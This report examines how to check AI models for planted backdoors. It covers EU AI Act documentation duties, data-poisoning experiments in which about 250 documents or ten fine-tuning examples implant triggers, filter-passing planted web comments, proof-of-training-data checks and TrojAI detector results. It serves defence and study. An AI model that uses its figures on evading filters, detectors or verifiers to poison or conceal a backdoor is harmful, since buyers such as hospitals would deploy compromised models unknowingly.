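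The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to keeping old versions of their documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also answer further questions from downstream providers, normally within 14 days, if the answers are necessary for understanding the model's capabilities and limitations or for complying with the Act. These answers may be more useful to a security team than the Form because the team can choose the question, although the provider can still protect trade secrets. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, so it must show in another way that it meets the same duties.

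Article 53 exempts many open-weight models from the requirements to draw up technical documentation and to provide information to companies that integrate the model. To qualify, the provider must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, are not exempt. The exemption is reasonable if the purpose is to help companies integrate the model, because they can examine it themselves, but it makes less sense for a team that wants to know the model's origin, because published weights don't come with a list of the training data.

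The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-weight developers must still publish a summary of their training content. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. *Recital 107* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Providers must name large public datasets, describe private ones and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

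A large developer that scraped a million domains would list the 100,000 from which it took the most data. If an attacker planted text on a small website, the site would probably be missing from the list. A popular site that anyone can edit would be listed along with thousands of other large sites, but the list would not identify the page the attacker changed. When a company modifies an existing model and becomes the provider of the new version, its summary covers only the data used for the modification and refers readers to the original model's summary. A team that wants the full history of the training data has to follow these references back, which it can't do if an earlier provider never published a summary.

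Many providers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the Commission issued the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began for new models. Older models have until August 2027. Tech Policy Press found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI when it checked. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries published by 7 August 2026, after a late rush, and estimated that 20 more were overdue. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges, because precise figures on the size and composition of datasets would allow closer scrutiny.

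California has a similar law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets (*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026). These summaries would be no more useful than the European ones for identifying a planted document.

### The Commission's first requests

The duties in Article 53 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can now request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* requires providers to answer requests for information and makes them responsible for incorrect,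 incomplete or misleading answers, even when a lawyer replies on their behalf.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be wrong, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on the requests on 26 August. According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company for failing to answer.

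The Commission sent one set of requests to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not name the companies. It sent a separate set, about copyright, to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. Borak (2026), writing for the news service MLex, reports that recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their security practices in response.

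None of the questions reported so far is about whether a developer has searched for poisoned data or backdoors. The questions about theft come closest, because an intruder who can copy a model's weights may also be able to change them.

An evaluation would go further, because the Commission would examine the model itself instead of the developer's account of it. The Commission probably lacks the staff to do this often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* reports that the AI Office will verify whether a provider has filled in the training-summary template correctly, but not whether the provider trained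 on any specific content.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

An AI bill of materials is an inventory that software can search, whereas a model card is written for people to read. Security teams already use such inventories to find which of their programs contain a faulty library, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover models and datasets. An AI bill of materials can list each component's supplier, version, licence and hash, and record how components are related, such as which dataset a model was trained on. It can also list the software libraries the model needs, which model cards often leave out.

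Northfield's card might describe Ward Notes as a well-known open model that Northfield fine-tuned on clinical notes. A complete bill of materials would identify the exact version of that open model and of each dataset. If researchers later found planted documents in version 3 of a public medical dataset, a hospital with bills of materials for 200 models could find the affected ones with a single search. If it had only model cards, it would need to read all 200, and many would not give the dataset's version.

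The hospital gets no warning from a bill of materials until somebody discovers the planted documents. The dataset's hash would match version 3 both before and after the discovery. A bill of materials is also less useful when a developer collects its own data from the web, because people outside the company are unlikely to examine that data and report a problem.

### How far to trust the developer's account

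Companies usually write the documents that security teams use to check them. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* notes that when Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity. The EU's rules don't remove this problem. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several organisations and researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

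A supplier's documentation can omit a backdoor because the supplier planted it and is hiding it, or because the supplier doesn't know about it. If somebody poisoned Northfield's training data, Northfield could describe its sources correctly and report its test results truthfully, and the hospital would still have no warning. A longer form would help only if it led somebody to find the planted examples, and even a full record of the data might not be enough.

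Defenders of documentation can reply that false statements create liability. A company that lies about its training data in reply to the Commission risks a large fine, and it may have to keep the lie consistent with its other records for ten years. Its staff can also expose the lie. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a whistleblower tool and a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider. These risks should deter an established company with customers in Europe, but they will have much less effect on an anonymous account that uploads an altered model to Hugging Face, or on an intelligence agency willing to let a supplier pay the fine.

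Documents also give a team claims to check against the model. If Northfield states that it trained Ward Notes from scratch, but a comparison of the weights shows that the model shares an ancestor with a public one, Northfield has made a mistake or concealed something. Either would be a reason to ask more questions before using the model. The team can also count the weights and repeat the tests reported in the card, though a match would not rule out a backdoor.

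Finally, a team can use the documents to decide what to test. If Northfield names the base model, the team can get a copy for comparison. If Northfield lists the required hardware and software, the team can test that configuration. This approach depends on the documents being accurate. A supplier that planted a backdoor triggered by Polish text could describe its model as English-only and hope that nobody tests it in Polish. The team should therefore be more careful about using the documents to leave tests out than to add them.

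Liability for false statements gives less protection against a backdoor the developer doesn't know about, because the developer can still describe its training process honestly. It may still encourage developers to look, since the Model Documentation Form has a field for the methods a provider used to detect unsuitable data sources, and a company may prefer to run some checks rather than admit it ran none. But the examples in that field are illegal content and unlawfully processed personal data, so a provider could fill it in without having looked for planted text. The hospital can use its contract to ask more specifically which searches for poisoned data and backdoors Northfield ran, on which version of the model, and what they found. Northfield can't know that its model has no backdoor, but it knows which searches it ran, and the contract can make it liable for a false answer.

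## The 250-document poisoning experiment and the use of training data records

How hard it is for Northfield to search its training data depends partly on how much planted text an attacker needs. Researchers used to express that amount as a share of the training data. At 0.1%, a typical figure in earlier experiments, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens of planted text, and larger models would take more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share hardly matters for simple backdoors, since about 250 documents were enough for every model they tried.

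### The experiment

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times, which made 72 models.

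The backdoor was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour because it can be measured during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured after fine-tuning.

The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing from at each step. A text has a perplexity of 200 if the model gives every token in it a probability of 1 in 200. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and the team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

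The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text the model had seen in between. Anthropic's chart shows that with 250 documents, the smallest model finished with a rise of about 240, while the larger ones reached roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the curves for the different model sizes almost coincide.

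Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern with other backdoors. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples they needed.

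### How far the result extends

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion weights or for more harmful behaviour. The figure of 250 applies to one simple backdoor, for which the threshold in the experiment was somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

A later experiment suggests that harmful behaviour can take far more than 250 poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned only the pretraining data, aiming to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger was present. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once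 in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so on only 10.5%. When the team cut the poison for the rare string to 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the rate fell to 1.4%, though this figure comes from a single training run and is a rough guide at best.

These experiments also gave different results on whether later training removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated the language switch in Pythia by fine-tuning it on 2,000 German questions with English answers. Those examples trained the model against the exact behaviour the backdoor produced, which a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could only do by luck. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over its rival. Ordinary fine-tuning removed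 most of it, and the larger models kept less of it than the smaller ones. By contrast, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived three stages of clean training and was strongest in the largest model. The behaviours differ enough that both results may be right, but a buyer can't assume that a supplier's later training has removed the effects of poisoned pretraining data.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning either. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

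### Ten examples during fine-tuning

An attacker who can fine-tune a finished model needs far fewer than 250 poisoned examples. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep. She fine-tuned an open-weight model until it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. This took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. She also found larger models easier to compromise.

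Paxton-Fear's test is much weaker evidence than the 72 models. The report gives no success rate, no comparison with clean fine-tuning, and no count of the models she tried. The two numbers also apply to different attackers. Ten examples can be a large part of a small fine-tuning set, and Paxton-Fear controlled the training, whereas an outsider who plants text on the web has no control over how it is used. Her test is most relevant to a team that downloads an adapted copy of a well-known model, because making a bad copy seems to take few resources. It is unknown how often anyone does this, and Semgrep says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

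### Whether filtering removes planted text

Developers discard most of what they collect from the web, which might remove planted text by accident. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would get through if an attacker posted comments on other people's web pages. They replaced existing comments with planted ones in saved copies of pages, not on live sites, and ran the copies through the filters used for OLMo, a family of fully open language models from the Allen Institute for AI.

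About 3.4% of pages had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in OLMo's training data. To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is a lot of work for a person but perhaps not for an automated campaign. The estimate covers only one developer's filters, and some sites may block automated posting in ways that don't show up in a saved page.

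The filters let planted comments through because they score each page as a whole for problems such as the wrong language, heavy repetition and poor writing. A comment of about 40 words barely changes the score of a decent page.

### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

Suppose Northfield gives the hospital all its training data, one billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. The hospital could read a random sample. If p is the share of poisoned documents, the chance that a sample of n documents contains none of them is about

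(1 − p)ⁿ

If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, the probability p that a randomly drawn document is poisoned is 0.00000025. A reader would need to draw about 3/p documents, or 12 million, for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. At a minute per document, that is 200,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work. A reader who recognises only half the poisoned documents they see would need to read 24 million to have the same chance of finding one.

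Random sampling works against cruder attacks. If one document in a thousand were poisoned, a sample of 3,000 would probably include at least one poisoned document. But an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents has no reason to plant a million, which is what that rate would require in a corpus of a billion.

A program can check all billion documents rather than a sample, but false alarms are a problem. If it caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms, or 400 for each poisoned document. The documents in the gibberish experiment might stand out because they turn into random text halfway through, although many broken web pages do the same. The documents that Hu and colleagues wrote read like ordinary technical prose, so a filter has very little to detect.

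Searching is much easier when the team knows what to look for. If another hospital discovers that a certain phrase makes its model misbehave, a program can check every document and find every exact copy of that phrase, whether there are 250 or only one. Finding none rules out only that phrase in that exact spelling. The model may still have a backdoor triggered by the phrase, because Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned to respond to a prompt that never appeared in its training data.

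### Tracing an output back to its source

A team that has seen a model produce something suspicious can search the training data for the text of that output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for OLMo, across trillions of tokens of training text. This is possible because the Allen Institute publishes the data. *Dolma* (2024) describes an early version, a corpus of three trillion tokens, and OLMo-1B, which the institute trained on it. The paper compares OLMo-1B with other models, including StableLM 2, whose makers had not shared the composition of their data, so outsiders could not trace its outputs in this way.

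OLMoTrace relies on an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. This puts all occurrences of a given phrase next to each other. To find them, a program compares the phrase with the middle entry in the list, keeps the half where the phrase must be, and repeats. Searching a trillion positions this way takes about 40 steps. The tool looks for the longest stretches of an output that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them.

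Exact matching works less well when copied text has been altered. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share.

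Tracing would probably work well against the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, because the agent issues a command with a fixed web address that also appears in the poisoned documents. A search for that address would find those documents. Tracing would probably fail against the gibberish backdoor, because each poisoned document contained different random text and the model makes up new gibberish each time. The team would have to search for the trigger instead.

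In either case, the team must first see the model misbehave, which a backdoor is designed to prevent. Tracing is therefore more useful for investigating an incident than for approving a model. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the output, since the model may have learned the same words elsewhere.

### What a useful record has to contain

All these searches need the text itself, so the training summary that the AI Act requires, which lists only the main sources, can't support them. Even a complete list of web addresses may not be enough, because pages change. Graf and colleagues describe earlier work showing that an attacker could buy expired web domains that a published dataset still pointed to, and so control what people who downloaded the dataset later would receive from them. A record should therefore include the documents as the developer collected them, or at least their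 hashes, so that a team can tell whether it has the same text.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite their documents before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the stranger kinds of planted text but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims in new wording. A search of the original pages might miss what the model learned, so the record also has to include the rewritten text.

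A training data record must also cover every stage of training. Even the most thorough record of the pretraining data would not include ten poisoned examples added in the final fine-tuning set. A backdoor inserted by editing the weights would not appear in any data record.

Open developers reveal their sources and filters, so an attacker can test planted text against the filters before posting it. Graf and colleagues raise this risk but did not measure how much it helps attackers. Anthropic argues that defenders have the advantage overall, because attackers must choose their documents first and defenders can examine the data and the model afterwards. This argument applies well to developers, who have the data, but much less to a hospital that has only the weights, unless the developer publishes its data or lets someone else search it.

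Finally, the record has to show the data actually used to train the model. If Northfield knew that its data contained planted text, it could give the hospital a clean dataset and claim to have trained Ward Notes on it. The hospital would then learn nothing about the model, even from a perfect search of that dataset.

### Checking that the data produced the weights

The most direct check is to repeat the training. Training changes the weights in small steps, each computed from a batch of examples:

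new weights = old weights − η · g

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the model's error on that batch changes as each weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. Anyone with the old weights, the batch and the settings can compute the new weights. If the recorded batch should move a weight from 1.00 to 1.02, but the weight is 1.05 in the developer's copy, then either the record is wrong or the developer changed the weight in some other way.

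Repeating a whole training run takes about as much computation as the original. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four machines with NVIDIA H100 chips to train a model with 1.3 billion weights on roughly 52 billion tokens. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the largest model in the gibberish experiment would take the same machines nearly 19 days, and a model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 23 years.

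A protocol called proof-of-training-data reduces this cost by repeating only parts of the run. With Northfield as the developer, it would work like this:

1. Northfield saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer state (the running averages that many training procedures use to choose each step), at regular intervals.
2. It publishes hashes of the training data in order, the code and settings, the starting weights and every checkpoint. It can't change any of these later without changing a hash.
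3. A verifier picks some intervals at random, and Northfield hands over the data and checkpoints for those intervals.
4. The verifier checks them against the hashes, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with Northfield's.
5. The verifier confirms that the starting weights came from a random number generator and that the final checkpoint matches the released model.

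This kind of partial rerun is practical when a developer publishes enough. For example, Souly and colleagues could restart Pythia's training from several points because its developers had released the code, checkpoints and optimizer states.

How much the verifier must repeat depends on where the hidden data is. Pythia's full run had 143,000 batches. Suppose a developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 batches, giving 143 intervals, and left 250 poisoned documents out of the record. If the documents were spread at random through the run, two randomly chosen intervals would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. If they were all in one interval, repeating ten intervals would give only a 7% chance of including it, and the verifier would have to repeat 136 for a 95% chance. Concentrated poison can also work. Souly and colleagues planted the language switch in Pythia with five batches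 of only poisoned examples, and it faded slowly during further clean training. A verifier should therefore always repeat the last few intervals, where a planted behaviour has had the least time to fade, along with some random ones.

Even after repeating the right interval, the verifier must be able to detect the difference that poisoned documents make to the weights. Different chips round numbers differently, so a rerun may not reproduce the weights exactly even if the developer was honest, and the verifier has to allow some mismatch. One poisoned document of average length would make up less than 0.1% of a batch the size of Pythia's, so a dishonest developer could hide the effect of a few documents if the verifier allows too much mismatch. But honest developers will fail if it allows too little.

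Even a perfect proof shows only that the recorded data produced the weights. If an outsider planted 250 documents on the web and Northfield collected them unknowingly, Northfield would record them honestly and pass the check. The proof would still be useful because the hospital would know the documents were in the record and could find them once someone discovered the trigger. A dishonest supplier could also pass by putting carefully disguised poison in the official record and relying on nobody recognising it.

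Northfield may also be unable to hand over its data, since it trained Ward Notes on clinical notes. The hospital would then need an independent verifier that both sides trust with the patients' records. Semgrep calls for independent verifiers to check the data, filters and training of models in general. Such a verifier could search the full training data record whenever a new trigger was discovered, and tell every customer whether its model was affected without showing any of them the data.

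## TrojAI: the US intelligence programme that tested backdoor detectors

If Northfield won't let anyone examine its training data, the hospital can only look for a backdoor in the finished model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, spent several years testing whether backdoors can be found this way. It announced its TrojAI programme in 2019, started it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. *TrojAI*, the programme's web page, gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing but has a backdoor that makes it label anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

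### How the tests worked

IARPA paid four groups of researchers, led by ARM, Peraton, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute, to build detectors. In each round, the groups received models labelled as clean or backdoored and used them to develop detectors, which they sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST ran the detectors offline on models the researchers had never seen and published the scores. Outside teams could also enter.

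NIST hid the test models so that nobody could solve the task by examining them by hand. Teams could submit a new version of their program about every 12 hours, so they might have adapted it to the test models by trial and error. NIST kept a third set of models in reserve to detect this.

According to Reese and colleagues, the testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest were simple malware classifiers, and the largest were language models with nine billion weights. Other rounds covered image classifiers, programs that answer questions about a text, and agents that play simple games.

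The testers varied the triggers to make the task harder. In the early rounds, a typical trigger was a coloured polygon on a traffic sign. Some polygons worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers changed the colours of the whole image, like an Instagram filter, and so defeated detectors that looked for a small patch. One later model failed to detect a zebra with a patch on it but still detected the other zebras in the picture.

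### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tried this on image classifiers from TrojAI's round 11. The average size of the weights distinguished backdoored models from clean ones no better than chance, although one might expect a backdoored network to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. But when the researchers measured each table of weights separately and trained a standard classifier on the results, it classified 64% of unseen models correctly.

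Huster and colleagues, most of whom work at Peraton, therefore let labelled examples determine which weights matter. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect clean and backdoored models with the same architecture.
2. From each weight, subtract the corresponding weight of a reference model, usually the public model from which all the others were fine-tuned. Rescale each table of weights, called a tensor, so that the numbers in different models have a similar spread.
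3. Test how well each tensor on its own separates clean models from backdoored ones, and keep the best 25.
4. Flatten these tensors into one long list of numbers, and keep the 1,000 that separate the models best individually.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which combines the 1,000 numbers into one score.

In step 4, the method measures how far each number's ROC-AUC is from 0.5. A weight with a ROC-AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because it reliably takes lower values in backdoored models. The final score is

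s = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + b))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the selected numbers from the suspect model, and the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on set how much each one counts. Fitting chooses the coefficients and the constant b to minimise the average, over all N labelled models, of the penalty for wrong scores:

−(1/N) Σ [y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

where y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Suppose a detector used only two numbers, with c₁ = 3, c₂ = −2 and b = −1. A model with the values 1.5 and −0.5 gives 4.5 + 1 − 1 = 4.5, which makes s about 0.99. A model with 0.1 and 0.2 gives −1.1, so s is about 0.25.

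This calculation doesn't depend on what the weights do, so the same method works on image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents. For the same reason, it can't show why a model got a high score.

The order of the neurons can make detection harder. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but moves its weights to different places in the list. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly share its neuron order, but models trained from scratch have no common order. For those, Huster and colleagues sorted the numbers in each tensor by size. On traffic-sign classifiers trained from scratch, this raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. On one group of fine-tuned classifiers, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, probably because sorting discards useful information about each weight's position.

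The method generally needs about 50 labelled models. To check Ward Notes, the hospital would need dozens of models with the same architecture and preferably the same base, some of them with backdoors. It would probably have to pay someone to train them, and that person would have to guess what kind of backdoor Northfield's model might contain.

Some weight analysis needs fewer examples because it starts from a theory of what a backdoor does to the weights. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, looked at a classifier's last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends every image to the same class, that class must accept a much wider range of features than the others. Its row therefore tends to have an unusually large sum, which a simple outlier test can detect. But an attacker can avoid this sign with a trigger that affects only one type of image.

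### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that makes it misbehave as a trigger would. For example, the toy spam filter has the output max(0, x₁ − 10x₂ − 2), where x₁ is the number of links and x₂ is 1 if the email has a certain feature. The filter blocks an email with five links, but removing three links or adding the feature would get it through. The feature affects the output ten times as much as a link does, so a program looking for the smallest change would find the feature.

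With images, the program looks for a patch. Let x be a clean image, p the colours of the patch, and m a mask that gives how much of each pixel the patch covers, from 0 to 1. The patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

To test whether a backdoor leads to class t, the program looks for the m and p that minimise

average error(f(x′), t) + λ · size(m)

where f is the suspect model. The error is small if the model assigns the patched images to class t, and λ sets how strongly the program prefers a small patch. It starts with an arbitrary patch, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Neural Cleanse, an early method, did this for every class and then compared the patches. If a tiny patch is enough to turn everything into a speed-limit sign, but every other class needs a large one, the model is suspicious.

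This search is harder with text, because a program can't change a word slightly. Researchers at Purdue University wrote a program that tried mixtures of words, such as 60% of one and 40% of another, and gradually narrowed them to a single word.

Trigger inversion can also be very slow. In round 10, detectors had ten minutes per model to find backdoors in networks that locate objects in pictures. Several existing methods would have taken about 50 hours per model, because they had to try every combination of object, position and target class. Purdue's detector, ODSCAN, took only a few hundred seconds because it quickly dropped combinations that made little progress.

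The extra computation produces better evidence. The hospital can add a recovered trigger to new inputs and see whether the model misbehaves, without having to trust the detector. It can also send the trigger to Northfield and ask for an explanation. Weight analysis gives only a score, so a supplier can reply that its model is merely unusual, and the hospital can't demonstrate any misbehaviour in response. But even a working trigger doesn't prove that anybody planted it. In the spam filter, the search would find the feature whether it was a secret phrase or the sender's presence in the recipient's address book.

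### The same detector in different rounds

Huster and colleagues ran the base version of their method, which doesn't sort the weights, in six rounds. NIST scored it on the hidden models. The table compares its ROC-AUC with that of the best detector from anyone else:

| Round | Models | Linear weight analysis | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detectors | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classifiers | 0.99 | 0.96 |
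| 13 | Object detectors | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question-answering models | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Game-playing agents | 0.89 | 1.00 |

One simple method did very well in five of the six rounds, which is impressive because rival teams usually adapted their detectors to each round. But in round 13 it was barely better than guessing. Huster and colleagues think their method failed there because the hidden models differed from the training models and had different triggers. A shortage of examples is probably not the main reason, because rounds 13 and 15 both had about 40 training models per architecture.

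A new trigger doesn't always defeat the method. Huster and colleagues trained a detector on small image classifiers with one kind of trigger and tested it on classifiers with another. With sorted weights, the ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0. But a security team can't know in advance whether the method will work on an unfamiliar backdoor.

The detector that scored 0.93 in round 13 was ODSCAN. It searches each suspect model from scratch, so it depends less on whether the model resembles earlier examples. However, it assumes that the trigger is a patch, and other trigger-inversion methods also scored poorly in some rounds. In round 4, three teams that used trigger inversion on the same image classifiers scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

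Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models got larger. That seems fair for round 13, but weight analysis did as well or better in rounds 10, 11 and 14, and it usually takes much less computation. A different weight-analysis program, from the International Computer Science Institute, took only about ten minutes to process all the test models in round 14.

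### Overfitting and model size

Reese and colleagues also report that the testers ran detectors from each of rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from the other two. Many detectors did not work well across all three rounds, even though all three used image classifiers. The detectors from ARM and the University of California, San Diego, did well in round 3 but poorly on the models from rounds 2 and 4. A team that included Purdue gradually did better, and some of its round 4 detectors also worked well on round 2 models and reasonably well on round 3 models.

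Detectors often scored better on the models their developers had trained them on than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. They did not score much better on the test models than on the reserve set, so developers had apparently not learned the test answers through repeated submissions. The published scores therefore seem to measure accurately how well a detector works on new models from the same round. They are a less reliable guide to how well it would work on a buyer's model, which comes from somewhere else.

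The test models were also a tiny sample of those an attacker could build. For round 4, the testers estimated that the settings they controlled, such as the type of trigger, allowed about 900 million models, of which they analysed about 300.

Larger models make weight analysis harder. The International Computer Science Institute kept the data and trigger fixed and found that its detector became less accurate as the models grew. One likely reason is that a large network has spare capacity, so the backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few obvious ones. Huster and colleagues suggest using models no bigger than the task requires, so that tampering is easier to detect. But other factors make the effect of size hard to isolate. Larger models also have more weights to compare, so a detector needs more examples to learn which ones matter, and some architectures seem to hide backdoors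 better than others of similar size.

### Perfect scores on language models

In the language-model round of April 2024, detectors from Purdue and SRI both had a ROC-AUC of 1.0. The final report nevertheless concludes that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The way the testers built the models partly explains this apparent conflict.

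The testers had fine-tuned each backdoored model to respond to a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed text. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Fine-tuning had repeated this phrase so often that the model would supply the last two words whenever given the first. SRI's detector looked for phrases whose beginning predicts the rest unusually well.

Purdue's detector, BAIT, looks for the fixed response instead of the trigger. If the response is "Click this link for more information", a backdoored model has learned this sequence so firmly that putting "Click" at the start of its answer makes the remaining words very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the model's vocabulary as the first one and checks whether the text that follows is suspiciously predictable. This is much easier than guessing a trigger of unknown length.

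The April round had only 12 hidden models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that misses one backdoor in ten would still catch all six about half the time. Purdue also tested BAIT on 125 language models, most of which it had fine-tuned itself, and reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. This larger test is better evidence that the idea works, but it still covers only backdoors with a fixed response.

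The testers realised that the fixed phrases had made the task too easy. For a later round, they trained models to answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product. The models wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so detectors had no single text to find. BAIT would probably do worse on such models. Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion scores from 17 rounds, but none from the advertisement round.

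No TrojAI model had more than nine billion weights, while some open-weight models now have hundreds of billions, so the programme provides no direct evidence about the largest models a company might download. Microsoft has since built a scanner for language models.

### Natural trojans

Detectors also flagged natural trojans, which are exploitable shortcuts that a clean model can learn. Trigger inversion finds them because it searches for any small change with a large effect. Purdue's researchers found that in some clean object detectors, a patch could cause the chosen error more than 50% of the time. Triggers recovered from backdoored models often worked only 50 to 70% of the time, because the recovered patch didn't exactly match the planted one. Success rate alone can't distinguish a natural trojan from a planted backdoor, so ODSCAN also measures the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

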